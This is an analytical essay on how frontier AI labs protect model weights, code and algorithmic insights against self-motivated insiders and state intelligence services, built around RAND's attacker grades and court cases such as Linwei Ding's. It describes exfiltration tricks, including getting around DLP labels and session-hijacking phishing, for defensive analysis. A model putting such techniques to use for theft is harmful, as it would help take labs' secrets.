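# Security controls at AI labs against state intelligence operations and self-motivated insiders

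## What an AI lab has to protect and how attackers are graded

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build, and most of its valuable assets are information. Its security controls are the technical, physical and personnel measures that stop people from stealing that information. The two main kinds of thief are employees who take secrets for personal gain, perhaps to win a better job or start a company, and state intelligence services, which can plan a theft for years and pay for it out of a national budget. Some defences work against both and some do not, and a lab has limited money, staff time and goodwill among its researchers to draw on. Most of the leading labs and most of the public cases of theft are in the United States.

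### Weights, code and ideas

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they are the product of expensive computing, training data and design research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all these costs but still needs hardware to run the model and its architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

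The size of the weights gives them some protection. A frontier model's file runs to terabytes, so copying it takes time and produces traffic that a security team can notice or slow down. A lab can also keep every copy on a small number of servers. Staff can do most work with a model through an interface that makes copying difficult, without free access to the raw file.

Source code is much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights report, mentions custom training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines to implement. That much code is only a few megabytes of text, which fits on any USB stick or in a personal cloud account. Engineers also need working copies, so code sits on laptops, in shared repositories and in old experimental branches that nobody has cleaned up. Even an AI coding assistant can leak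 code if it has access to the whole codebase and suggests one team's work to someone on another.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They include ways of training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently, as well as knowledge of what a lab tried and found not to work. Some are recorded in code or documents, and others are only in a few researchers' heads. Experts at RAND's 2025 workshop on the subject discussed insights that one person could pass to another in a 30-minute call. Some of the most important ideas in the field are also among the most compact. The workshop's participants thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

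An insight may be worth more to a thief in the long run than a working model. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a lab trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned this method before it was published could have used it to improve every later model of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years of progress at that rate is three halvings, so a rival who obtained all of it would need about an eighth of the computing. But a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so a thief who lacks them will do better to pass it to an organisation that has them.

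### Who might take them

A *self-motivated insider* is a person with legitimate access who decides alone to take secrets, usually for a new job, a start-up or money. A *tasked insider* also has legitimate access, but collects on the instructions of an intelligence service. The service trains some tasked insiders to be strong applicants before the lab hires them, and recruits others who already work there. The two kinds of insider differ in who directs the theft, but they may hold the same job, have the same permissions and want the same files.

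A self-motivated insider can therefore become a foreign agent. An intelligence service can look for an employee who already has a grievance, a debt or a wish to sell secrets, and offer money. It can also use threats. In a standard method that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the service persuades someone to commit a small breach that seems harmless, then tells them it was serious and threatens to expose them unless they keep cooperating. If an engineer has already copied files for private reasons, the service can skip the first step. Someone with a selfish motive may also already be working for a foreign state. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, did it for money.

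An *outside state operation* does not need an insider at the lab. Its staff may exploit software flaws, steal passwords, tamper with equipment before delivery or eavesdrop on meetings. In 2004, for example, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. Real operations usually combine several techniques, and recruiting an insider can be one of them. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 techniques that could help someone steal weights, and the 2026 report lists 44 that could help someone steal insights. The additions include drawing secrets out in friendly conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees, none of which would work for stealing a terabyte file of weights.

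### RAND's two scales

To compare such different attackers, RAND sorted their operations into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5). RAND based the scales on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at frontier labs and two insider-threat specialists. The figures below are rough judgements that RAND offers as thresholds along a continuum.

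| Grade | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
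| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | About 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
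| OC5 | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

The grades describe operations, and a single country can mount operations of several grades. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, while OC5 covers only their few most important operations. A lab defending against China or Russia therefore needs to judge how badly that state wants what the lab has, as well as what the state could do. The budgets cover only the specific operation, not the tools and networks the state built earlier for other targets. An agency that already has a stock of unpublished software flaws can use one more with little extra spending.

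RAND put a lone employee in OC3 with a gang of ten professional hackers because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The employee has far less money and skill but starts inside, and a senior researcher may already have permission to open what the hackers would spend months trying to reach. The measures needed for each overlap only in part, and SL3 includes both sets. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

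Placing insiders at OC3 fits someone who acts alone, such as an engineer who copies a repository to impress a new employer. It fits less well when an intelligence service directs the insider. The lab may see the same download if a service chose the repository, supplied the equipment and arranged for someone to collect the copy, but the engineer is then part of an OC4 or even OC5 operation, backed by professionals in human intelligence (collection through people).

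RAND's claims for the levels also weaken towards the top. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, or most of them. For SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five grades of attacker and added a separate set of defences for insights to those for weights. A lab can aim for a different level on each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go for the weights.

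### The main controls

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects files and traffic and blocks or reports sensitive material as it leaves approved systems. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want this limit to be enforced physically, so that it holds even if every other safeguard around the weights has failed. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the labs.

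If a lab capped an outgoing link at one megabit per second, sending out a one-terabyte file of weights would take about three months. Five megabytes of source code would take 40 seconds, and a page of notes on a new training method would take a fraction of a second.

Compartmentalisation limits each person's access to the secrets their work requires, so one thief or one stolen password exposes less. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is software that learns the normal activity of each account or device and flags departures from it, such as a sudden rise in downloads or a first visit to another team's files. These departures may or may not point to real thieves, who are rare in any workforce.

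Vetting means checking people before they receive access, and sometimes again afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers, from baseline checks for the least sensitive posts to verified interviews with the candidate and referees for the top two. When someone leaves, the lab holds a departure review. It cannot recover what the person remembers, but it cuts off their access, recovers their devices, seeks confirmation that no company data remain in their personal accounts and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality.

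Supply-chain checks cover the software, hardware and services that a lab buys or builds on. Staff review outside code before they use it, freeze approved versions to prevent unnoticed changes, examine equipment for tampering and assess suppliers' security. Attackers other than states also pose this danger. In December 2022, hackers substituted a malicious package for one component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

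### Building before the attacker is known

A lab could buy some of these controls and have them running within weeks, but others take years. Thiergart and colleagues focused their draft on the slow ones, such as secure buildings, hardware procurement and the organisation needed to vet and monitor staff. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, and argue that this is possible only if the slow work begins now. For example, a lab that wants security features in AI chips has to press the manufacturer for them while the chip is still being designed. RAND generally advises labs to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but makes an exception for slow measures when a lab expects to climb several levels within a few years.

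Waiting for evidence of the attacker is a poor alternative. According to RAND, most intrusions by highly capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that has caught two departing engineers and no spies therefore has very little evidence about whether spies have targeted it.

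RAND's framework describes what a lab would probably need to protect a given asset against a given grade of attacker, but the lab has to decide which asset and which grade to plan for. A lab may therefore have to choose this year between tighter limits on what its researchers can copy and a shielded facility that will open in 2029, without knowing whether the next attempt will come from an employee with a job offer or from an intelligence service.

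## The case for planning around ambitious insiders

One answer to that choice is to plan for the employee with a job offer elsewhere. The argument is that employees with valid access and commercial aims committed the AI thefts that prosecutors have proved in court, so a lab should spend first on controls against such people. The lab would limit what each employee can open, use DLP to monitor what leaves the network, and look closely at anyone about to leave.

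The court record is short, and much of it consists of accusations. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) accuses Weibao Wang of stealing trade secrets from Apple, which was working on autonomous systems. The AI lab xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, over files it says he took before a planned move to a rival. The fullest evidence comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers while he looked for work in China and then founded a company there. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, and that verdict stands. The judge threw out a second verdict for economic espionage (trade secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls).

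Ding closely fits the description of a self-motivated insider. Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company when he uploaded the documents, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Chhabria later wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quoted him as saying that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent to make money from the documents.

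The Department of Justice is appealing, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Prosecutors had argued that Ding could have planned as early as May 2022 to partner with state bodies to make his company succeed. Even on that account, he was a founder seeking partnerships with the government without orders from an intelligence officer.

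### Hiring, job search and first upload, 2019 to May 2022

Ding started work at Google on 13 May 2019, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. He therefore had permission to read confidential documents about the chips and the systems that connect them. His contract bound him to secrecy and forbade outside work that competed with Google. The company also logged file transfers, ran a DLP system and compared where employees scanned their badges with where their accounts connected from. Before Ding copied anything, Google had some form of most of the controls that this view puts first.

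How well Google limited access is in dispute. The Department of Justice said that Google restricted the documents to employees whose work concerned them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury convicted anyway, so it must have accepted that Google took the reasonable measures the law expects of a trade secret's owner. But a company can meet that standard and still leave documents open to far more people than need them. Narrower access would have reduced what Ding could take but not eliminated it, since his job covered the same subject.

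The Wire China reported that Ding began looking for work in China in August 2020, when he wrote to a recruiter over WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. During 2021 and early 2022 the recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success; one thought he lacked experience developing GPUs. Google apparently didn't know about the search, and looking for another job is not misconduct. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files to a personal Google account.

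Google's DLP failed at this step. Ding had copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A Google security manager testified that the copying removed information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). Google's software used such information, including authors' identifiers and the name of the source folder, to decide what to flag. Google logged the uploads, but it logged about six million uploads and downloads a day across the company, and nobody picked out Ding's. A cruder rule based on the number of files might have worked better, since sending 129 PDFs to a personal account in one day is odd whatever they contain.

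### A second job and a start-up, June 2022 to November 2023

Ding received emails about a formal offer from Rongshu on 13 June 2022, 23 days after the first upload. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and company stock. Ding never told Google about the offer. Google's rule against competing work relied on employees to report themselves, and no independent check caught the omission. He uploaded more files in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600.

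In August Yuan asked whether Ding knew the library of documents on Google's internal site, and whether he would tell Rongshu's staff about it. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge stopped being confidential once they left the job. No software at Google could have inspected what he passed on from memory.

Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, where he joined meetings with investors. Google told employees to report remote work abroad and automatically restricted network access for anyone travelling to China, but neither measure exposed his second job. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more of Google's documents when investors asked for more technical detail. This run of uploads ended on 2 May 2023. Behaviour analytics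 might have detected such bursts of uploading.

Prosecutors' count of the files Ding took grew from more than 500 in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 in the superseding indictment a year later. The government's final figure was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The 105 documents that prosecutors identified as trade secrets described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and nobody accused Ding of taking model weights.

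By 30 May 2023 Ding was acting as chief executive of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and had applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. In August he uploaded a product video from his work laptop to a personal account and let anyone with the link watch it. Prosecutors said the technology in the video was Google's. They also said he set up an email account in a Google vice-president's name to write his own reference, then installed a voice-changing program on the laptop before a scheduled call. Google's logs recorded the upload and a MiraclePlus executive opening the video three days later, but no one at Google acted on these records.

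The Department of Justice says that on 20 November Ding signed 7 per cent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. MiraclePlus denies investing in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. On 24 November Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing and told them the company would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

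Around early December, Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the schemes Chinese authorities use to reward people for bringing research home from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. Again, the only control that covered this step was his duty to tell Google about outside work. The application came seven months after the main uploads had ended. At a hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did that autumn, Courthouse News reported.

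### Discovery, December 2023

Google's security staff finally detected an upload by Ding on 2 December, when he sent 66 files to a second personal account while in China. The automatic limits on travellers had not prevented it. Some of the files held information about employees, and investigators worried that Ding might be about to leave and take colleagues with him.

On 4, 6 and 8 December his intern scanned his badge at the office so that he appeared to be working there. Google had an alert for accounts that connect from one place while their owner's badge opens a door in another, but the company failed to flag the mismatch, according to The Wire China. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office. If so, badge records did not reliably show where employees were.

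A senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work, had no other job and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement saying he had deleted all his copies, and Fuller closed the case.

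This was probably Google's easiest chance to stop him, but it accepted his word despite suspecting him. Google already had logs of more than 1,000 earlier uploads, which investigators found when they searched his history three weeks later. Camera footage of the office entrance would have exposed the badge scans.

Ding downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after he signed the statement, according to the Department of Justice announcement *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. Google controlled neither the account nor the computer. On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he emailed his resignation.

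Ding resigned 18 days after a security interview, which was an obvious reason for a departure review. But he still had network access two days after resigning, when he tried to open a series of internal documents. Google's permissions kept him out of some of them, so access limits worked at least in part.

Around 29 December, someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing presentation. Security staff cut off Ding's network access about an hour later, searched his past activity and found the uploads. But the next morning Ding entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. Google collected the laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, a day before his flight and more than 19 months after the first upload.

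### What a lab would pay for first

In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, McConnell (2026) uses the case to recommend that companies set up a formal programme joining security, legal and personnel staff, regularly review who can reach what, and set stricter rules for their most valuable systems. He also recommends combining signs of unusual downloading with behavioural signs, such as undisclosed business interests. McConnell, a lawyer at the American firm BakerHostetler, presents Google as a model of early detection and prompt reporting. Google did report promptly once the tip arrived, but it had already closed the case that came from its own detection.

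To plan around people like Ding, an AI lab would decide which documents matter most and who needs them for current work, then withdraw access when a project ends. It would also block uploads to personal storage, or hold them for approval, on any machine that can open those documents, so that a thief could not get past the check just by removing a label.

A lab planning around ambitious insiders would also fund investigators. Google recorded nearly every important step Ding took on its network, but nobody connected the records until a stranger gave the company a reason to look. Whenever an upload looks wrong, a lab could require investigators to search the person's past transfers and check where the person is and whether they have registered a company or spoken at an investor event. Most labs have far fewer employees than Google, so they have less activity to review, though they may also have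 fewer people to do it.

Departure checks would have to go back many months. Ding's main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last month would have found only the 66 files that Google already knew about. The lab would also cut off an employee's access to its most sensitive documents on the day they resign, even if they have two weeks left to work.

A lab with these priorities would postpone the measures aimed mainly at outside state operations, including shielded buildings, hardware inspections, custom security features in chips, and a physically enforced limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights. None of these would have hindered Ding, who took documents using his work laptop. Postponing them would save a lot of money, but the lab could not put the slower ones in place quickly if it then found evidence of a spy.

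### The thefts that nobody has found

The court record includes only thefts that someone detected, and a competent intelligence service leaves fewer traces than Ding did. The record may therefore understate the share of thefts carried out by intelligence services. Suppose that lone employees and intelligence services each carry out 20 thefts, and that investigators discover ten of the employees' thefts but only one of the services'. The public record will then contain ten times as many thefts by employees, although the two threats are equally common. These detection rates are invented, but the record would be skewed in the same direction whenever investigators discover a much smaller share of the services' thefts than of the employees'.

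The need for proof in court further skews the count of convictions. A career motive leaves evidence in job applications and investor pitches. But a prosecutor can show that an intelligence service directed a theft only by proving what passed between the employee and an officer trained to hide it. The count is therefore weak evidence that self-motivated insiders are the more common threat.

The court record is equally weak evidence that spies are the greater threat. Google found Ding's uploads because he had promoted himself on stage in Beijing under his own name. An engineer who took the same documents and quietly joined a competitor would have given nobody a reason to call Google. There may be many such engineers in the industry, and they would be missing from the court record too.

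Defenders of the insider-first view can reply, without counting cases, that a lab that cannot stop an amateur cannot stop an intelligence service either. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing he also called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but a theft can be both persistent and clumsy. Ding copied and pasted, lent out his badge and lied in an interview. A service that recruited someone in his job could tell that person to do the same, and would presumably not let them give a conference talk like Ding's.

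McConnell thinks that insiders with different motives call for different safeguards, but against an insider who steals patiently for a state, he suggests strong data loss prevention, long-term behaviour analytics and compartmentalisation. Google needed better versions of all three against Ding. The case for planning around ambitious insiders is therefore strong where an intelligence service works through an employee's ordinary access.

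The reply is much weaker when applied to an outside operation. A rule against uploads to personal storage will not stop intruders who exploit an unpublished software flaw or tamper with a server before delivery. The reply is therefore a good reason to start with failures that are easy to fix, like Google's, but a poor one for delaying defences that take longer to put in place.

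## The case for planning around state intelligence services

A second answer is to plan for the intruders whom a ban on personal uploads would not stop. Supporters of this view argue that an engineer who takes documents to a start-up may reduce the lab's lead over a competitor, whereas an intelligence service that takes the weights of a frontier model gives a foreign government the model itself. They would therefore have the lab design its security against a service such as China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian spy agency, even if some controls are then stricter than needed to stop any other thief.

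### The argument from stakes

Linwei Ding needed investors to profit from Google's documents, and his search for investors exposed him. Anyone who sells a product built on a stolen model takes a similar risk, because the owner may recognise it and sue. A government can secretly run the model in its own data centres and give copies to its armed forces and favoured companies. It can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards that make it refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons. The lab cannot get the file back or switch off the copies.

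A lab can compare the two threats by expected loss, which is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that the lab sees a 20 per cent chance each year that an employee will leave with valuable documents, and a 2 per cent chance that a state will take its weights. If it counts the first harm as 1 and the second as 50, the expected loss is 0.2 from the employee and 1 from the state. The state is then five times as large a threat, although its theft is ten times less likely. This result depends on the harm assigned to the state's theft. If that number were below 10, the employee would be the larger threat. Much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company, so a lab that counts only its own losses will choose a lower number than a government would.

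To decide where to spend, a lab needs to know how much each defence would reduce its expected loss, as well as how large that loss is. Suppose $10 million of better employee controls would cut the chance of an insider breach from 20 per cent to 5. If a breach by a state would do 50 times as much damage, the same money spent against a state would do as much good by cutting the chance of that breach from 2 per cent to 1.7. Stakes that high make even a small reduction worth paying for, but the lab needs some reason to think that the money will achieve it. If a determined service would get in anyway, the size of the loss does not justify building the defence.

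A service can also try again after it fails. An intelligence officer whose phishing email fails can send another next month, whereas an employee caught copying files usually loses their job and their access. If a service makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success falls to about 18 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a lab that detects one can fix the weakness behind it, and the service also learns from its failures.

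An intelligence service can also vary its methods from one attempt to the next. It might steal a contractor's password to get a staff directory, use the directory to find an engineer with debts, and pay the engineer to say which supplier maintains the servers. A lab that had designed its security around the threat from departing engineers might notice none of these steps.

The argument is weaker if the thief is short of chips. US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, so its government could probably run fewer copies of a stolen model than an American lab could. Weights also lose value as newer models replace them. The stakes are therefore highest when a model is far ahead of anything the state could build or download and the state has the computing power to use it.

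### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about AI that might soon match and then surpass people at most intellectual work. He argued that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought and had left their secrets easy for the Chinese government to steal. He thought protecting algorithmic insights was urgent because the labs were already developing the methods behind future systems. Model weights would matter most once models could do AI research themselves, since a state that stole them could run many copies as researchers and quickly catch up. The United States would then lose the lead he thought it needed to take time over safety. He concluded that private companies could not protect themselves from a determined state without the government's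 help.

The essays describe the labs of 2024 and rest largely on a forecast about what AI would become. By October 2026 the FBI was treating the threat as current. Its director, Kash Patel, said the bureau viewed protecting the technological secrets behind AI as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", Mint reported. He was announcing the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi employee of OpenAI whom prosecutors accuse of trying to record audio with a device planted behind a television in a company conference room. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a federal recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The charge does not show that a state was behind the device.

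A warning from a former employee would need similar care. Suppose a researcher who had just left a lab said they were 90 per cent certain that spies worked there. The researcher might have based that figure on things they had seen, but a security team could not learn from it whom to investigate, which service had sent the spies or what the spies had taken. Outsiders could not give the figure much weight without the evidence behind it.

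The labs already warn their staff about spies. In one scenario from OpenAI's training, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about their work. According to Mint, OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe their whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. The playground scenario shows what OpenAI fears, but it isn't evidence that such an approach has happened.

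### How Xu Yanjun went after GE Aviation

The fullest public account of a state going after a company's secrets through an employee comes from the case of Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). From at least 2013, he looked for experts at leading aviation companies and arranged for them to visit China. One of his targets was GE Aviation's composite jet engine fan, which no other company had managed to copy. The Department of Justice described the operation when a federal jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021.

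In March 2017 a GE Aviation engineer was invited to give a talk at a university in China. Academics and engineers often receive such invitations, and nothing in this one suggested that an intelligence service was involved. About two months later the engineer gave the talk and met Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for an association that promoted science and technology. Xu had so far asked only for things a university host might ask for, but the engineer had accepted travel costs and a fee from him and his colleagues.

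In January 2018 Xu asked for information about "system specification, design process". By then GE Aviation was cooperating with the FBI, and as part of that the engineer emailed Xu a two-page document with a label warning against disclosing proprietary information. Xu carried on despite the label, which helped prosecutors show that he knew he was asking for proprietary information.

In February, Xu asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work laptop. He could have used it to choose which documents to request, although the directory itself contained no designs. He also suggested meeting in Europe during one of the engineer's business trips. If the engineer had brought the laptop, Xu could have copied the files without sending anything across GE's network, where DLP software might have detected the transfer. Xu travelled to Belgium on 1 April 2018, and the police arrested him there.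 He later received a 20-year sentence, and the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Xu's other work combined recruitment with hacking. Prosecutors said that he and his colleagues arranged to copy visiting experts' computers in their hotel rooms while the MSS took the visitors out to dinner. He was also involved in an operation against a French engine maker, in which an employee at its Chinese site planted malware on a visiting French colleague's laptop to reach the company's network in France. A lab with good defences against hacking and a good insider-threat programme could still miss an operation like this if the teams running them did not talk to each other.

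This is much stronger evidence of a foreign state's role than anything in Ding's case. Prosecutors tried the intelligence officer himself, Xu, and the jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage. With government help, GE Aviation turned an approach to its engineer into a controlled operation, and Xu never obtained the fan technology. But Xu was after aircraft parts and was caught, so the case cannot show how often intelligence services target AI labs or how often they succeed.

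States have also recruited people inside the American technology industry. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. According to Mint, prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Saudi Arabia wanted to find its critics, and Twitter had the records. An intelligence service with no interest in an AI lab's model weights might likewise recruit someone there to read customers' conversations.

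### The evidence from 2026

*Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the American cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes a group that the company considers aligned with China. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that in February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at a US think tank for comments on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist.

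The July emails began with an invitation to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report, and contained no malicious links. Anyone who replied received a link to what looked like a shared folder with a Microsoft login window. The fake window passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as the victim typed them. Once Microsoft accepted the login, the attackers could capture the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in. One-time codes could not stop this attack because the victim supplied a valid one.

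Proofpoint attributed the campaign to the Chinese group based on its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, according to KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. The campaign targeted fewer than ten people, which suggested to Proofpoint "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The attackers used the Anthropic employee's identity only as bait. The campaign is good evidence that someone is working hard to learn about American AI policy, but it provides little evidence about theft from labs.

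In 2024, a Chinese-speaking group tried to put malware on the devices of fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* lists OpenAI employees among the group's targets. The small number of targets suggests that the group chose them individually, although targeting these people falls far short of stealing a model.

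The most prominent allegation of 2026 concerns Nvidia, whose chips many labs use to train their models. US intelligence officials believed a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was spying for the MSS, according to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang amid allegations*. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's chips in two years. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Beijing called the spying claim "groundless speculation". Nvidia announced an independent investigation by its board, which said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

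The allegation looked weaker by the end of November. Officials told congressional staff they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed the woman to spy on Huang, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. They said the MSS had approached her for information and she had been in contact with it, but they had no indication that she had disclosed anything significant. Some officials consider anyone who passes information to the MSS a spy, whatever the reason. Others note that Chinese business leaders often have to stay in touch with the security services.

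Two days after that briefing, officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were still debating the question, according to AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged her with spying. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

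The original allegation, even if correct, concerns chips and influence over a chip company, not stolen weights, but it bears on how much warning a company can expect. The Korea Times reported that Huang said he never received a "defensive briefing", a government warning about a person who may be working for a foreign service. Yet according to the Hindustan Times, Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, had overseen a classified memo on the matter in the spring. If both accounts are right, officials worried for months about a possible approach to Huang without warning him. A lab cannot assume that the FBI will intervene in time, as it did at GE Aviation.

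### What the lab would fund first

A lab that planned around intelligence services would start with counterintelligence, meaning work to find out who is trying to recruit, deceive or spy on its people. It would hire staff who know how these services operate and give them a working relationship with the FBI. Employees would report paid trips, unusual consulting offers and strangers who keep asking about their work. The lab would have to treat these reports as routine, because an engineer who fears losing their job over an innocent lecture won't report the next request either. Executives and policy staff would need the same help as engineers, since a service may want to learn the lab's plans or influence its decisions.

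Nvidia has begun to build a team of this kind. Huang told the Senate that the company had created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that until then Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia's changes are mainly meant to keep chips from the wrong buyers, whereas an AI lab would need the same kind of team to protect its model weights and research.

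The lab would also spend early on securing its supply chain, because an intelligence service that tampers with a server or a software package can get into the lab's systems without deceiving any employee. It would keep its model weights on isolated systems with as few users and outside connections as the work allows. It would start slow measures, such as constructing secure buildings, before it had any proof of a spy.

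To pay for all this, the lab might put off some of the measures that would have caught Ding, such as searching past uploads or checking whether employees have founded companies. Isolation would still protect the weights from someone like him, but it would do much less to protect design documents like the ones he took, which hundreds of engineers read every day. A lab that spent most of its budget on isolating its weights could still lose its next training method if an employee uploaded the documents to a personal cloud account.

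### The theft that nobody has shown

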